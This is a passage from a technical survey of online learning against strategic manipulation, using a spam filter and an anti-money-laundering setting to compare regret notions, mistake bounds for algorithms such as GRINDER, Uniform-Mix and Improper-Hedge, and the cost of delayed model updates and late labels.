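with the learner's loss averaged over any random choices it makes. The comparison classifier gets its own history, as if the learner had used it from the start. The usual definition of regret has $L_t(f_1, \dots, f_{t-1}, f)$ in the last sum instead, so the opponent goes on reacting to what the learner really did in the past.

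Arora and colleagues use a simple case to show how ordinary regret can mislead. Suppose that whenever the learner makes a certain choice, the opponent gives every option the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always makes this choice suffers the maximum loss in every round after the first. Its ordinary regret still stays below a constant, because its own choice has made the recorded losses of the alternatives just as high. Policy regret reveals the failure if making some other choice throughout would have led to a lower total loss.

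Stackelberg regret is the special case of policy regret in which the opponent has no memory. If each sender looks only at the version in force, then $L_t(f_1, \dots, f_t) = \ell(f_t, z_t(f_t), y_t)$, the earlier versions drop out, and the formula for policy regret turns into the formula for Stackelberg regret. Dong and colleagues accordingly call Stackelberg regret a form of policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, make the same connection for games that pass through changing states. (They say that such an opponent has a memory of 1, because they count the current choice, while Arora and colleagues count only earlier choices and say 0.)

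The special case also shows that the no-regret learner in the example went wrong by scoring a classifier on inputs that senders had written for a different one. With memoryless senders, the usual regret, as Arora and colleagues define it, equals Stackelberg regret, because their loss already includes the sender's response to the current classifier. A learner that judges each classifier only by its mistakes while in use would therefore find that $h$ errs on 20% of inputs and $h'$ on 25%, and would settle on $h$. Trying every classifier separately is slow when there are many, and better algorithms exist.

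### Why some memory has to fade

Against an opponent with unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent reacts only to the learner's first choice. He picks any classifier $g$ that the learner has some probability $p > 0$ of choosing first. Every classifier has zero loss in round 1. If the learner chose $g$, every classifier has a loss of 1 in each later round, and otherwise the loss stays at zero. The learner's expected loss is therefore $p(T-1)$. Using any other classifier from the start would have given zero loss, so policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly in $T$. The usual regret is zero, because it takes the learner's first choice as given, and all classifiers then have the same loss in every round.

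It is far-fetched that a spammer would punish a filter forever for its first version, but less far-fetched that an early version would have some permanent effect. For example, it might teach attackers something about the filter that stays useful against every later version. By the theorem, no learning method can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as a classifier that would never have revealed this.

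Learning becomes possible again if memory is bounded, meaning that the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary no-regret algorithm, make it keep each choice for a batch of more than $m$ rounds, and then give it the batch's average loss as feedback. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch can still reflect earlier choices. In the remaining rounds the opponent behaves exactly as he would if the learner had always made this choice, which is the behavior used to define policy regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same idea in its definition. It compares the learner with the best fixed policy, where each policy is evaluated against the response the adversary settles into after that policy has been used for $m$ episodes.

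Longer batches waste fewer rounds on leftover reactions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With a fixed number of options, the best batch length gives policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$, while ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 after a million rounds. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that an opponent with bounded memory can force regret that grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$ even on a learner that sees the loss every option would have given, so the extra regret isn't just a flaw of the batching method.

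Even with bounded memory, it can be impossible to keep both policy regret and external regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this with a small reward scheme. The proof predates the theorem of Chen and colleagues and rests on a different argument. A player gets ½ if he repeats the choice he made in both of the last two rounds, 1 if those two choices were the same and he now switches, and nothing if they differed. His best plan is never to switch, which gives him ½ in every round. But in each round switching would have given him 1, so his external regret grows by ½ per round. He can keep external regret low only by getting almost no reward, which makes his policy regret high.

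The same paper has a more encouraging result for opponents who pursue their own interests. It calls an algorithm stable if its behavior changes only slightly when the other side's last few moves change, and many standard algorithms are stable. If both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. But the theorem covers only opponents who adjust gradually to past play, so it does not apply to a spammer who reads the current threshold and jumps to it.

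Bounded memory also needs a careful definition. Liu and colleagues point out that a player who can recall only the last round may still pass information forward through his own moves. For example, an opponent who attacks whenever he attacked in the previous round can keep attacking indefinitely without remembering what started it. Their main condition is therefore that the influence of earlier events on a player's behavior fades exponentially, and they prove that sublinear regret requires some limit of this general kind on the opponents' memory.

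### What an operator can measure

External regret is easy to calculate from ordinary logs of submitted features and true labels, because the operator can run any other classifier over them and count its mistakes. Routine tests on past data work the same way, and in the example above, an operator relying on such a test would keep using $h'$.

Operators can't compute Stackelberg regret from the logs this way, because they usually don't know the original features. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their algorithms on simulated data.

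With a model of how senders respond, the operator can narrow down what another classifier would have decided. Chen and colleagues observe that if the reach is $\delta$, the sender's true features lie within $\delta$ of the submitted ones, so anything the sender might have submitted to another version lies within $2\delta$ of them. If another classifier's boundary is further away than that, the operator knows how it would have classified this sender. The limits are tighter in the trust-score filter because senders only ever raise their scores. Suppose the reach is 1.5 and a genuine message arrives at 8, which is the threshold. Its true score is between 6.5 and 8, so the highest score it could reach is between 8 and 9.5. Any threshold up to 8 would have accepted it, and any threshold above 9.5 would have rejected it. For thresholds in between, the operator can't tell. Adding up the certain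 and uncertain cases gives lower and upper limits on Stackelberg regret, though both are only as reliable as the estimate of the reach.

The operator can instead test each candidate by using it in a random share of the rounds and counting the mistakes it actually makes. About a thousand messages under each version would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 25%. The comparison is fair only if senders know which version they face and respond to that version alone. If they also react to earlier versions, the operator has to keep each candidate in use until their behavior settles, and no trial is long enough if they never forget those versions.

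## How few mistakes can a learner guarantee?

For the trust-score filter, the learner can guarantee no more than six mistakes, provided that some threshold is perfect once everybody has responded to it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, giving 101 possible thresholds. The learner always uses the middle one of those not yet ruled out. If spam gets in, every lower threshold would also have let that spammer in, so the learner rules out the current threshold and all lower ones. If the filter rejects a genuine sender, every higher threshold would also have rejected that sender, so the learner rules out the current threshold and all higher ones. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining thresholds, so after six mistakes only the perfect one can be left.

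The spammer at 5 with a reach of 2.5, who beat the halfway rule every time, gets past this learner's first two thresholds, 5 and 7.5. The third, 8.8, stops him and still admits the genuine sender at 7. The learner doesn't need to estimate anyone's reach or work out a true score. It relies only on the thresholds being in order, so that a mistake at one rules out every threshold on one side of it.

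Most classifiers can't be ordered by strictness like this. With two features, one boundary may be stricter about the words in a message and another about its links, so the learner can conclude little about one from a mistake by the other. The limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes then depends on how much it can conclude from each one.

### Linear classifiers

Under some assumptions about the spammer, the learner can improve its classifier in small steps. Dong and colleagues suppose that a spammer with true features $x$ who faces the weights $w$ sends the features $z$ that maximise $w \cdot z - c(x,z)$. The cost $c$ must depend only on the change $z - x$, be convex, and be positive for every nonzero change. Making a change $k$ times as large must also multiply its cost by $k^r$ for some $r > 1$.

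Squared distance is the simplest example. If the cost is $a|z-x|^2$, the spammer's best change is $w/(2a)$, which raises his score by $|w|^2/(2a)$. The learner's logistic loss on his message is then

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,w \cdot x + |w|^2/(2a)}\right),$$

which is a convex function of $w$. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a false bottom. If the cost were merely proportional to distance, the model would break down, because a spammer for whom it paid to move at all would want to move infinitely far.

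The learner sees neither $x$ nor $a$, so it can't calculate the slope of the loss for spam. It observes only the loss at the weights it used, so it tries slightly altered weights and estimates the slope from the resulting losses. Genuine senders do not manipulate in this model, so the learner can calculate the slope exactly for them. The regret would grow like $T^{3/4}$, the usual rate for estimated slopes, if every sender were a spammer, and like $\sqrt{T}$, as in ordinary gradient descent, if none were. With a mixture of senders, the regret falls between these two rates.

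This guarantee applies to logistic or hinge loss, not to the number of mistakes. Hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the filter errs, so an upper bound on hinge loss also limits mistakes. But this compares the filter's mistakes with the best classifier's hinge loss, which can be much larger than the number of mistakes that classifier makes.

Chen and colleagues count mistakes directly. Since their spammer only wants to pass, there is no slope to follow. Their algorithm, GRINDER, assumes a known reach $\delta$ and divides the space of all possible weights into regions, starting with a single region that contains everything. In each round:

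1. The learner picks a region at random, favouring regions that are large and have a low estimated loss, and draws its weights at random from inside that region.
2. The sender responds, and the learner sees his features $z$ and his label.
3. The learner cuts the space of weights into three parts: the weights that would certainly accept this sender, the weights that would certainly reject him, and those whose boundary passes within $2\delta$ of $z$, for which it can't tell.
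4. For every region where the answer is certain, the learner updates the estimated loss. It divides each observed loss by the probability of getting such an observation, which makes up for the rounds in which it learns nothing about that region.

Write $V$ for the volume of the whole space of weights and $v$ for the volume of the smallest region after $T$ rounds. The Stackelberg regret is then at most of order

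$$\sqrt{T \,\ln(TV/v)\,\ln(V/v)}.$$

If the smallest region is a trillionth of the whole after a million rounds, the bound is about 34,000, ignoring constants. But $v$ depends on which senders arrive. If they arrive in an order that halves the smallest region every round, $\ln(V/v)$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound exceeds the number of rounds. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* makes this objection to GRINDER. Some dependence on the volume is unavoidable, however, because Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\sqrt{T\ln(V/v)}$, where $v$ is the volume of the smallest region created by the senders' own features.

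GRINDER is also too slow for practical use. Computing the volume of a region with flat sides is #P-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it. Even if computing volumes took no time, the running time would grow like $T^d$ with $d$ features. In simulations with two features and a thousand rounds, an approximate version did better than EXP3, a standard method that uses only whether the current version made a mistake. It did better because it also used what each response revealed about versions that the learner had not used.

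### Why a majority vote can be wrong for ever

Many manipulations are discrete changes rather than movements over a distance. For example, an applicant can't open a fraction of a credit card. Ahmadi and colleagues, in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, describe such changes with a manipulation graph. Each node is a set of features, and an edge joins two nodes if a sender can turn one into the other. A sender makes at most one move, and only if it gets him accepted. The maximum degree $\Delta$ is the most neighbours any node has. The learner knows the graph and chooses from a finite class $H$ of $|H|$ classifiers. We assume for now that one of them is perfect.

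When nobody manipulates the inputs, a learner can keep mistakes low with the halving algorithm, which classifies each input by majority vote among the classifiers that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of those classifiers, so a learner that starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes.

With manipulation, the same algorithm can err in every round. Suppose a letter is either plain or has one stamp, in one of ten colours. A sender can put any stamp on a plain letter or take a stamp off, but can't do both. There are ten classifiers, one for each colour, and each accepts only letters with a stamp of its colour. In the graph, the plain letter is at the centre of a star with ten points, so $\Delta$ is 10.

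Each colour gets one vote out of ten, so the majority rejects every letter. When a genuine sender arrives with a plain letter, Halving wrongly rejects him. Any of the ten classifiers would have accepted him if used alone, because he would have added the right stamp. Halving therefore cannot eliminate any of them, and it repeats the mistake every time he returns.

Letting the classifiers vote on what would happen after the sender's response does not solve the problem. All ten would in effect accept a plain letter, so the majority now accepts plain letters and rejects stamped ones. A spammer whose letter has a red stamp removes it and gets in. Only the classifier for red would have accepted him, so the learner could cross that classifier out if it knew about the stamp. But it sees a plain letter, so it again crosses out nothing, and the same mistake can happen in every round.

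Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem by accepting on far less than a majority. Their learner accepts a node if at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the surviving classifiers accept it. The updates follow from what each kind of mistake reveals:

- If spam gets in at some node, a perfect classifier must reject that node, since the spammer was able to reach it. The learner crosses out every classifier that accepts it, which is at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of them.
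- If the filter rejects a genuine sender, he has not moved, so the learner sees his true features. It was rejecting all the nodes within his reach, of which there are at most $\Delta+1$, and fewer than a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the classifiers accept any one of them. More than a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ must therefore reject them all. A perfect classifier would have given him somewhere to go, so the learner crosses these out.

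Every mistake removes at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the classifiers and never the perfect one. After $M$ mistakes at most $|H|(1 - 1/(\Delta+2))^M$ are left, and since this can't fall below 1,

$$M \le (\Delta + 2)\ln|H|.$$

In the stamp example, this learner starts by accepting all ten colours and rejecting plain letters. Each time it lets in a spammer, it can cross out a colour, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

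No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than nine mistakes. The adversary sees the classifier the learner is about to use. If it accepts plain letters or any colour of stamp, he can choose a spammer with a stamp whom it will accept, and only the classifier for that colour would also have accepted him. If it accepts nothing, he sends a genuine plain letter, which none of the ten classifiers would have rejected. The learner errs every round, and each time at most one of the ten classifiers makes the same error, so after nine rounds at least one has made no mistakes. By the same argument, the adversary can force $\Delta - 1$ mistakes in general.

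If no classifier has to be perfect, the adversary never needs to stop. After $T$ rounds the learner has made $T$ mistakes, while the ten classifiers have made at most $T$ between them, so the best has made at most a tenth as many as the learner. A deterministic learner may therefore have to make $\Delta$ times as many mistakes as the best fixed classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues come close to matching this with a softer version of the vote, which cuts a classifier's weight by a factor of $e$ instead of crossing it out. It makes at most

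$$e(\Delta+2)(\ln|H| + \mathrm{OPT})$$

mistakes, where OPT is the number that the best classifier makes. With $\Delta = 10$ the multiplier is about 33. If the best classifier errs on 1% of a million inputs, the learner may err on 33% of them, and once the best classifier errs on more than about 3%, the bound exceeds the number of rounds.

### An exact count for deterministic learners

A bound in terms of $\Delta$ and $|H|$ can be much too pessimistic for a particular class. In the trust-score filter with a reach of 2.5, a sender can raise his score to at most 25 different values. Edges here go only one way, so $\Delta$ counts the changes a sender can make. With 101 thresholds, the biased vote guarantees at most 124 mistakes, although a learner can guarantee at most six.

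When nobody manipulates, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee is exactly the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. It can be pictured using a tree that describes an adversary's plan, with an input at each node. The adversary shows the learner the input and always declares the learner wrong, calling the input spam if the learner accepted it and genuine if the learner rejected it. He then follows the branch for the label he declared. On every path, at least one classifier in the class must agree with all his labels. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

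Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, draw the corresponding tree for senders who manipulate. Each node $x$ has one branch for a genuine sender at $x$ whom the learner rejects, and one for each node $v$ that a sender at $x$ can reach, including $x$ itself, for spam that the learner accepts at $v$. The test for each path is also looser, because the learner can't tell where a spammer accepted at $v$ started. That mistake doesn't rule out a classifier that would have stopped at least one of the senders who could have ended up at $v$.

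For any class and any graph, the depth of the deepest such tree equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can guarantee. The algorithm that achieves this number keeps a list of the classifiers that are still possible. It accepts a node if finding spam there would lower the strategic Littlestone dimension of that list, and rejects it otherwise.

Each wrong acceptance then lowers the dimension by construction. A wrong rejection lowers it too. Suppose the list has dimension $k$ and the learner rejects a genuine sender at $x$. The learner was rejecting every node within his reach, so spam at any of them would have left the dimension at $k$. If the wrong rejection also left the dimension at $k$, every branch below $x$ would lead to a tree of depth $k$, and together they would make a tree of depth $k + 1$, which contradicts the assumption that the list has dimension $k$.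 Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* also covers the case in which no classifier is perfect, using a large collection of learners, each based on a guess about when mistakes will happen and where the senders involved came from. The mistake bound still includes $\Delta$ times the number of mistakes the best classifier makes, as the earlier lower bound requires.

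### Drawing the version at random

The adversary in the stamp example depends on knowing which classifier comes next. Suppose instead that the learner draws one at random, after the adversary has chosen the sender but before the sender responds. The sender still sees the version he faces. (Hiding the draw from him is a different matter, and in this model it makes things worse for the learner.)

With ten colours left, a spammer with a red stamp gets in only if the learner draws the classifier for red, which happens with probability 1/10. Otherwise the learner rejects him, sees his stamp, and crosses out red without having made a mistake. The next spammer gets in with probability 1/9, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.9, whereas a deterministic learner can't guarantee fewer than nine.

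*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* turns this advantage into an algorithm for any graph and any finite class that contains a perfect classifier. The algorithm, Uniform-Mix, fixes a small probability $p$ at the start and then does the following in each round:

1. With probability $p$, the learner accepts everybody, which reveals the sender's true features. It crosses out every classifier that would have made a mistake on him.
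2. Otherwise the learner draws one of the surviving classifiers, each with the same probability, and uses it. It crosses out nothing, even if the classifier errs.

To see why this works, let $q$ be the share of surviving classifiers that would err on the next sender. In an ordinary round the learner errs with probability $q$. In a round where it accepts everybody, it gets rid of exactly this share. So the senders who cause the most mistakes in ordinary rounds are also the ones who teach the learner most when it accepts everybody. The number of survivors can't fall below 1, and from this it follows that the expected number of mistakes is at most

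$$pT + \frac{1-p}{p}\ln|H|.$$

Here $pT$ is the expected number of rounds in which the learner accepts everybody, and the rest comes from the ordinary rounds. Choosing $p = \sqrt{\ln|H|/T}$ balances the two terms and keeps the total below $2\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$.

With 1,000 classifiers and a million rounds, $p$ is about 0.0026, so the learner accepts everybody in about 2,600 rounds. The bound is about 5,250 mistakes, which is worse than trying the classifiers one at a time and dropping each at its first mistake. That method makes at most 999 mistakes. The paper therefore combines the two methods to get the smaller of the two guarantees. Uniform-Mix is useful when there are many classifiers or few rounds. With a million classifiers and a million rounds, it guarantees at most about 7,400 mistakes, while the bound for trying them one at a time is 999,999, almost one mistake per round.

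The model also assumes that the sender in each round is chosen before the learner draws its version. A real spammer who could see the current version and choose when to send would wait for a round in which the filter accepts everyone.

For infinite classes, the paper gives a similar algorithm whose expected number of mistakes is of order $\sqrt{T d \ln\Delta}$, where $d$ is the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Combining it with the best earlier deterministic method gives a bound of order $\min(\sqrt{T d\ln\Delta},\, d\Delta\ln\Delta)$.

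Random draws sometimes help less than they do with the stamps. Suppose there are $n$ passes and $n$ kinds of spammer. A spammer of kind $i$ can forge every pass except pass $i$, and classifier $i$ accepts only pass $i$. The adversary secretly picks one kind and keeps sending spammers of that kind, so only one of the $n$ classifiers stops them. If the learner draws any other classifier, it lets the spammer in and finds out only that that classifier is wrong. On average, the learner makes at least about $n/4$ mistakes before it finds the right one.

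If the learner accepted everybody, the spammer would show up without a forged pass and the learner would see his kind, ending the search. To prevent this, the adversary uses the learner's probabilities, which he can see, though he can't see its draws. Whenever the learner's probability of accepting inputs other than the passes exceeds about $1/\sqrt{T}$, he sends a decoy, a spammer who gets in if the learner does accept such inputs but reveals nothing about the secret kind. A learner that stays below this limit needs about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds to see the secret kind and errs in most of them, unless it finds the right classifier by trial first. A learner that keeps exceeding the limit lets in about $\sqrt{T}$ decoys.

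Every learner, randomised or not, can therefore face a case where it makes on the order of $\min(n, \sqrt{T})$ mistakes. In terms of the Littlestone dimension $d$, this bound becomes $\min(\sqrt{Td}, d\Delta)$. The bound settles a question that Ahmadi and colleagues left open. Once the number of rounds exceeds $d\Delta^2$, a randomised learner faces the same worst-case lower bound as a deterministic one, of order $d\Delta$.

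### When no classifier is perfect

Crossing out classifiers stops working if even the best one makes mistakes, because the learner eventually crosses them all out. The usual remedy is to give each classifier a weight, pick classifiers at random with probability proportional to their weights, and lower the weights of those that do badly. But the learner needs the senders' true features to do this.

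Ahmadi and colleagues avoided this problem by updating the weights only after rounds in which the learner accepts everybody. Against an adversary who fixes the whole sequence of senders in advance, they split the rounds into blocks and accept everybody in one random round of each block, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}(\ln|H|)^{1/3}$. Against an adversary who adapts as the rounds proceed, their regret is roughly $T^{3/4}$. Ordinary online learning achieves $\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, and it was not clear whether manipulation made the larger regret unavoidable or better algorithms could reduce it.

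*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* shows that it was a weakness of the algorithms. The new algorithm, Improper-Hedge, still accepts everybody with probability $\sqrt{\ln|H|/T}$, but it also learns from every sender it rejects, since a rejected sender has not manipulated.

These extra observations arrive unevenly, because rejections are rare when most of the weight lies on lenient classifiers. The algorithm deals with this by scoring each classifier against the policy of accepting everybody. A classifier that would have accepted the sender gets 0, because it does as well as that policy. A classifier that would have rejected him gets +1 if he is genuine, because it makes one more mistake than the policy, and −1 if he is a spammer, because it makes one fewer. Only the classifiers that would have rejected him need an update, and the learner sees his true features whenever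 it draws one of them. The more weight these classifiers carry, the more they affect the learner's own results and the more often it can update them. The occasional rounds of accepting everybody let it update the classifiers with very little weight.

The learner divides each score by the probability of seeing it, with a small correction that keeps rare observations from changing the weights too much. The expected Stackelberg regret is then at most $8\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, even against an adversary who adapts. This bound is the best possible up to a constant factor, because ordinary online learning is the special case where senders never manipulate, and it has a lower bound of the same order.

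For 1,000 classifiers, a million rounds and $\Delta = 10$, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Learner | Most mistakes if some classifier is perfect | Most mistakes if the best classifier errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Tries classifiers one at a time | 999 | no guarantee |
| Biased vote (weighted if none is perfect) | 82 | about 326,000 |
| Uniform-Mix, on average | about 5,250 | no guarantee |
| Improper-Hedge, on average | about 21,000 | about 31,000 |

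The learner is called "improper" because it sometimes uses a classifier from outside its class, the one that accepts everybody. The paper proves that this is necessary. In the example with the forged passes, a learner restricted to the $n$ classifiers can only search through them, so its regret is at least of order $n$ if there are that many rounds. This exceeds the ordinary rate when $T$ is below about $n^2/\ln n$, which is about 145,000 rounds for 1,000 classifiers and about 70 billion for a million. An operator who can never accept everybody, even for one message in four hundred, may therefore have to use a much slower learner.

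### What breaks the guarantees

All the algorithms for manipulation graphs assume that the learner knows the graph. If it doesn't, even seeing a sender's true features is of limited use. If a learner accepts everybody and finds that a sender with a plain letter is a spammer, it still has to know which stamps he could have added before it can rule out the classifiers that would have accepted him. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Shao, Blum and Montasser proved in 2023 that the number of mistakes can then be of order $|H|$, which is no better than trying the classifiers one at a time.

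Partial knowledge of the graph still helps the learner. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a learner can safely use a graph with too many edges, as long as it contains all the real ones, but $\Delta$ then becomes the degree of the larger graph. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* considers a learner that knows only a list of graphs, one of which is the true one. The bound depends on the list's length only through its logarithm, but $\Delta$ now counts every manipulation that appears in any graph on the list. A short list of very different graphs can therefore raise the bound more than a long list of similar ones.

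Most of the algorithms also need labels for the inputs they reject, which a mail filter may never get. Without them, the biased vote can fail in the same way as halving. If the stamp example has three more classifiers, which reject all ten colours and plain letters, each colour gets one vote in thirteen. This is less than the required one in twelve, so the learner rejects every stamp. It turns away a genuine sender with a plain letter, receives no label showing the mistake, and never changes the vote.

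Uniform-Mix does not have this problem. It learns only in rounds where it has accepted everybody, so every label it uses belongs to an accepted message and its guarantee is unchanged. Improper-Hedge gets its advantage from the labels of rejected senders, so it loses that advantage without them. The learner can then fall back on the older method of updating only after accepting everybody, whose regret grows as $T^{3/4}$. For 1,000 classifiers and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this raises the regret from about 2,600 to about 67,000.

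The trust-score filter shows the same effect on a small scale. A learner that sees labels only for accepted mail can't search from the middle, because it would never find out if it had picked too high a threshold. It can start at 0 instead and move to the next threshold above whatever score a spammer got in with. This learner never rejects a genuine sender, since it passes over a threshold only after a spammer has met it. But if it doesn't know the reach, the spammer at 5 with a reach of 2.5 gets in 26 times before the threshold rises to 7.6, compared with twice when the learner sees all labels.

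The guarantees also fail for some infinite classes. If a threshold can be any real number, the class of thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension, and an adversary can force mistakes indefinitely. The adversary tracks the interval of thresholds consistent with all labels so far and presents a sender whom half of that interval would accept. He then gives the sender whichever label the learner is more likely to get wrong. Half of the interval still fits every label, so some threshold remains perfect, yet the learner errs at least half the time on average. This argument doesn't require manipulation. The proof of the lower bound for GRINDER uses a similar sequence, with senders who never change their features.

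The adversary needs unlimited precision for this, and real scores are seldom that precise. In the threshold filter, recording scores to two decimal places instead of one raises the guaranteed limit only from six mistakes to nine. A gap between the scores of genuine mail and spam helps the learner even more. In the original example, the perfect thresholds always fill a range 2 wide. If that range lies somewhere between 0 and 10, a learner that keeps halving the interval makes at most two mistakes, even if a threshold can be any real number.

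Manipulation can make an infinite class easy to learn. Suppose everybody can imitate everybody else, so that the manipulation graph joins every pair of nodes. The size of the class, its ordinary Littlestone dimension and $\Delta$ may all be infinite, in which case the earlier bounds give no finite guarantee. But any classifier that accepts something in effect accepts everyone, so a perfect classifier exists only if all the senders are genuine or all of them are spammers. The learner accepts everybody until the first spammer gets in and rejects everybody after that, so it makes at most one mistake.

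## How much does the delay before the model is replaced cost?

The mistake bounds so far are for a learner that updates after every input, so if a spammer gets a message past the classifier, the next sender faces a new version. Few operators update that fast, and until the new version is in place, the spammer can send the same message again.

### What has to happen first

Before a better version can replace the current one, somebody has to notice that spam is getting through. The learner then needs true labels for those messages, the training program has to fit a new version to them, and the operator has to test and deploy it.

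Labels often take longer to arrive than the computation takes. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) describes how labels are produced in anti-money-laundering work. A bank flags a transfer, a financial intelligence unit reviews it, and a determination follows, typically after weeks to months. That timing comes from a general description of the procedure, not a measurement. In the paper's model, launderers watch which transfers the authorities freeze and rearrange their own before the labels for that period arrive.

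A bank in this position that retrains every day deploys about thirty versions a month, but none of them has learned from labels on that month's scheme, so they are practically the same to the launderers. The delay that matters therefore lasts until the bank deploys a version that has learned from the attack, and cutting the training time from a day to an hour hardly shortens it.

### Each mistake, W times over

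Take a learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes if it updates after each one. Now let every version stay in force for $W$ inputs. The learner can pass only the first mistake under each version to its algorithm and ignore everything else. The algorithm then goes through the same kind of sequence as before, so it meets at most $M$ mistakes. At most $M$ versions ever err, each of them errs at most $W$ times, and the total is at most

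$$M \cdot W.$$

The argument needs an algorithm that changes its classifier only after mistakes, which the biased vote and the repaired Perceptron both do.

An attacker reaches this upper bound by repeating each move $W$ times. The learner learns no more from $W$ identical messages than from one. So if the attacker can force a deterministic learner to make $M$ mistakes without delay, he can force $M \cdot W$ with the delay.

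In the trust-score filter with a reach of 1.5, the learner that follows the halfway rule lets in two messages before the threshold moves out of the spammer's reach. If each version handles 10,000 spam messages, he sends 10,000 with a score of 6 and, after the update, 10,000 with a score of 6.5. A total of 20,000 messages get in before the third version stops him.

| Learner | Update after every input | Each version handles 100 inputs | Each version handles 10,000 inputs |
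|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway rule, reach 1.5 | 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Middle threshold, 101 thresholds | 6 | 600 | 60,000 |
| Biased vote, 1,000 classifiers, Δ = 10 | 82 | 8,200 | 820,000 |

The last two rows are guarantees for any sequence that some classifier labels without error, while the first row applies only to this one spammer. The delay also multiplies mistakes on genuine senders, because a version that wrongly rejects one of them keeps rejecting similar senders until it is replaced.

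### Hours and inputs

Operators usually plan in hours, but the delay in the bound is a number of inputs, and the attacker decides how many he sends per hour. Suppose one recipient in a hundred complains about spam and the operator reacts after 50 complaints, which takes 5,000 spam messages. Suppose also that labelling, retraining and release then take ten hours, however much spam arrives in that time.

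| Spam per hour | Hours to notice | Hours until replacement | Spam let in per version | Spam let in by two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 11 | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 505,000 | 1,010,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the operator's response time falls by about half while the amount of spam grows fiftyfold. An operator who tracked only response time would think things were improving. Capping each sender's messages per hour limits $W$ directly, provided the spammer can't open more accounts.

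### Labels that arrive late

The product $M \cdot W$ is useful only if some classifier makes no mistakes. If every classifier makes mistakes, the learner has to settle for low regret, and a standard method extends regret bounds to late labels. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, trace this method to 2002 work by Weinberger and Ordentlich.

Suppose each label arrives two rounds late, so the label for round 1 arrives at the end of round 3. The operator runs three separate copies of the learner. The first handles rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second handles rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third handles the rest. The label for a copy's previous decision always arrives before its next turn, so each copy runs as it would without a delay.

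With a delay of $D$ rounds it takes $D+1$ copies, and each handles about $T/(D+1)$ rounds. If the learner's regret after $n$ undelayed rounds is at most $f(n)$, the total is at most

$$(D+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{D+1}\right).$$

The total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because the best classifier for the whole sequence can't do better on any copy's share than the best classifier for that share. The same argument works for Stackelberg regret if senders respond only to the current version. It fails if they also remember earlier versions, because the copies take turns and each sender's behaviour would depend on versions from other copies.

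For a learner with a $\sqrt{T}$ bound, the formula gives $\sqrt{(D+1)T}$. A delay of 99 rounds raises the bound for a million rounds from 1,000 to 10,000. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) notes that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. According to Joulani and colleagues, the worst case is a sequence that changes only every $D+1$ rounds. A spammer produces such a sequence by repeating a successful message until an updated filter blocks it.

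Delay does proportionally more harm if the learner would otherwise have done very well. In Orabona's guessing game, regret after a million rounds stays below about 59. With a delay of 99 rounds and a hundred copies, each playing 10,000 rounds, the bound becomes $100 \times (4 + 4\ln 10{,}000)$, or about 4,080, which is nearly seventy times as much. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (Foster and Simchowitz, 2020) uses the same construction for a learner whose regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proportional increase is largest for a learner with a fixed mistake bound $M$, because each copy may make all $M$ mistakes, for a total of $(D+1)M$, the same product as before.

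If each input and its label come independently from one fixed source, delay increases regret much less. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds an amount on the order of the number of labels still outstanding. With a delay of 99 rounds, ignoring constants, a regret of 1,000 becomes about 1,100 instead of 10,000. This result does not cover attackers who respond to the filter, because their inputs do not come from a fixed source.

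Joulani and colleagues also allow the delay to vary. Their method starts a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for labels, so the number of copies is one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at any time. A bank that handles 10,000 transfers a day and waits thirty days for each label would need about 300,000 copies, each of which receives about twelve transfers a year. Ignoring constants, the regret bound for the year's 3.65 million transfers rises from about 1,900 with no delay to over a million.

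Flaspohler and colleagues object that this wastes data because every copy learns in isolation. Their algorithms, developed for weather forecasting, train one learner on all the data and let it use a "hint", which is a guess about the losses it has not seen yet. Good hints remove much of the extra loss caused by delay, and even with bad hints the learner keeps the optimal worst-case rate. A simple hint is that the next losses will resemble the last ones observed. This guess would often be right against a spammer who keeps sending the same message, until he changed it.

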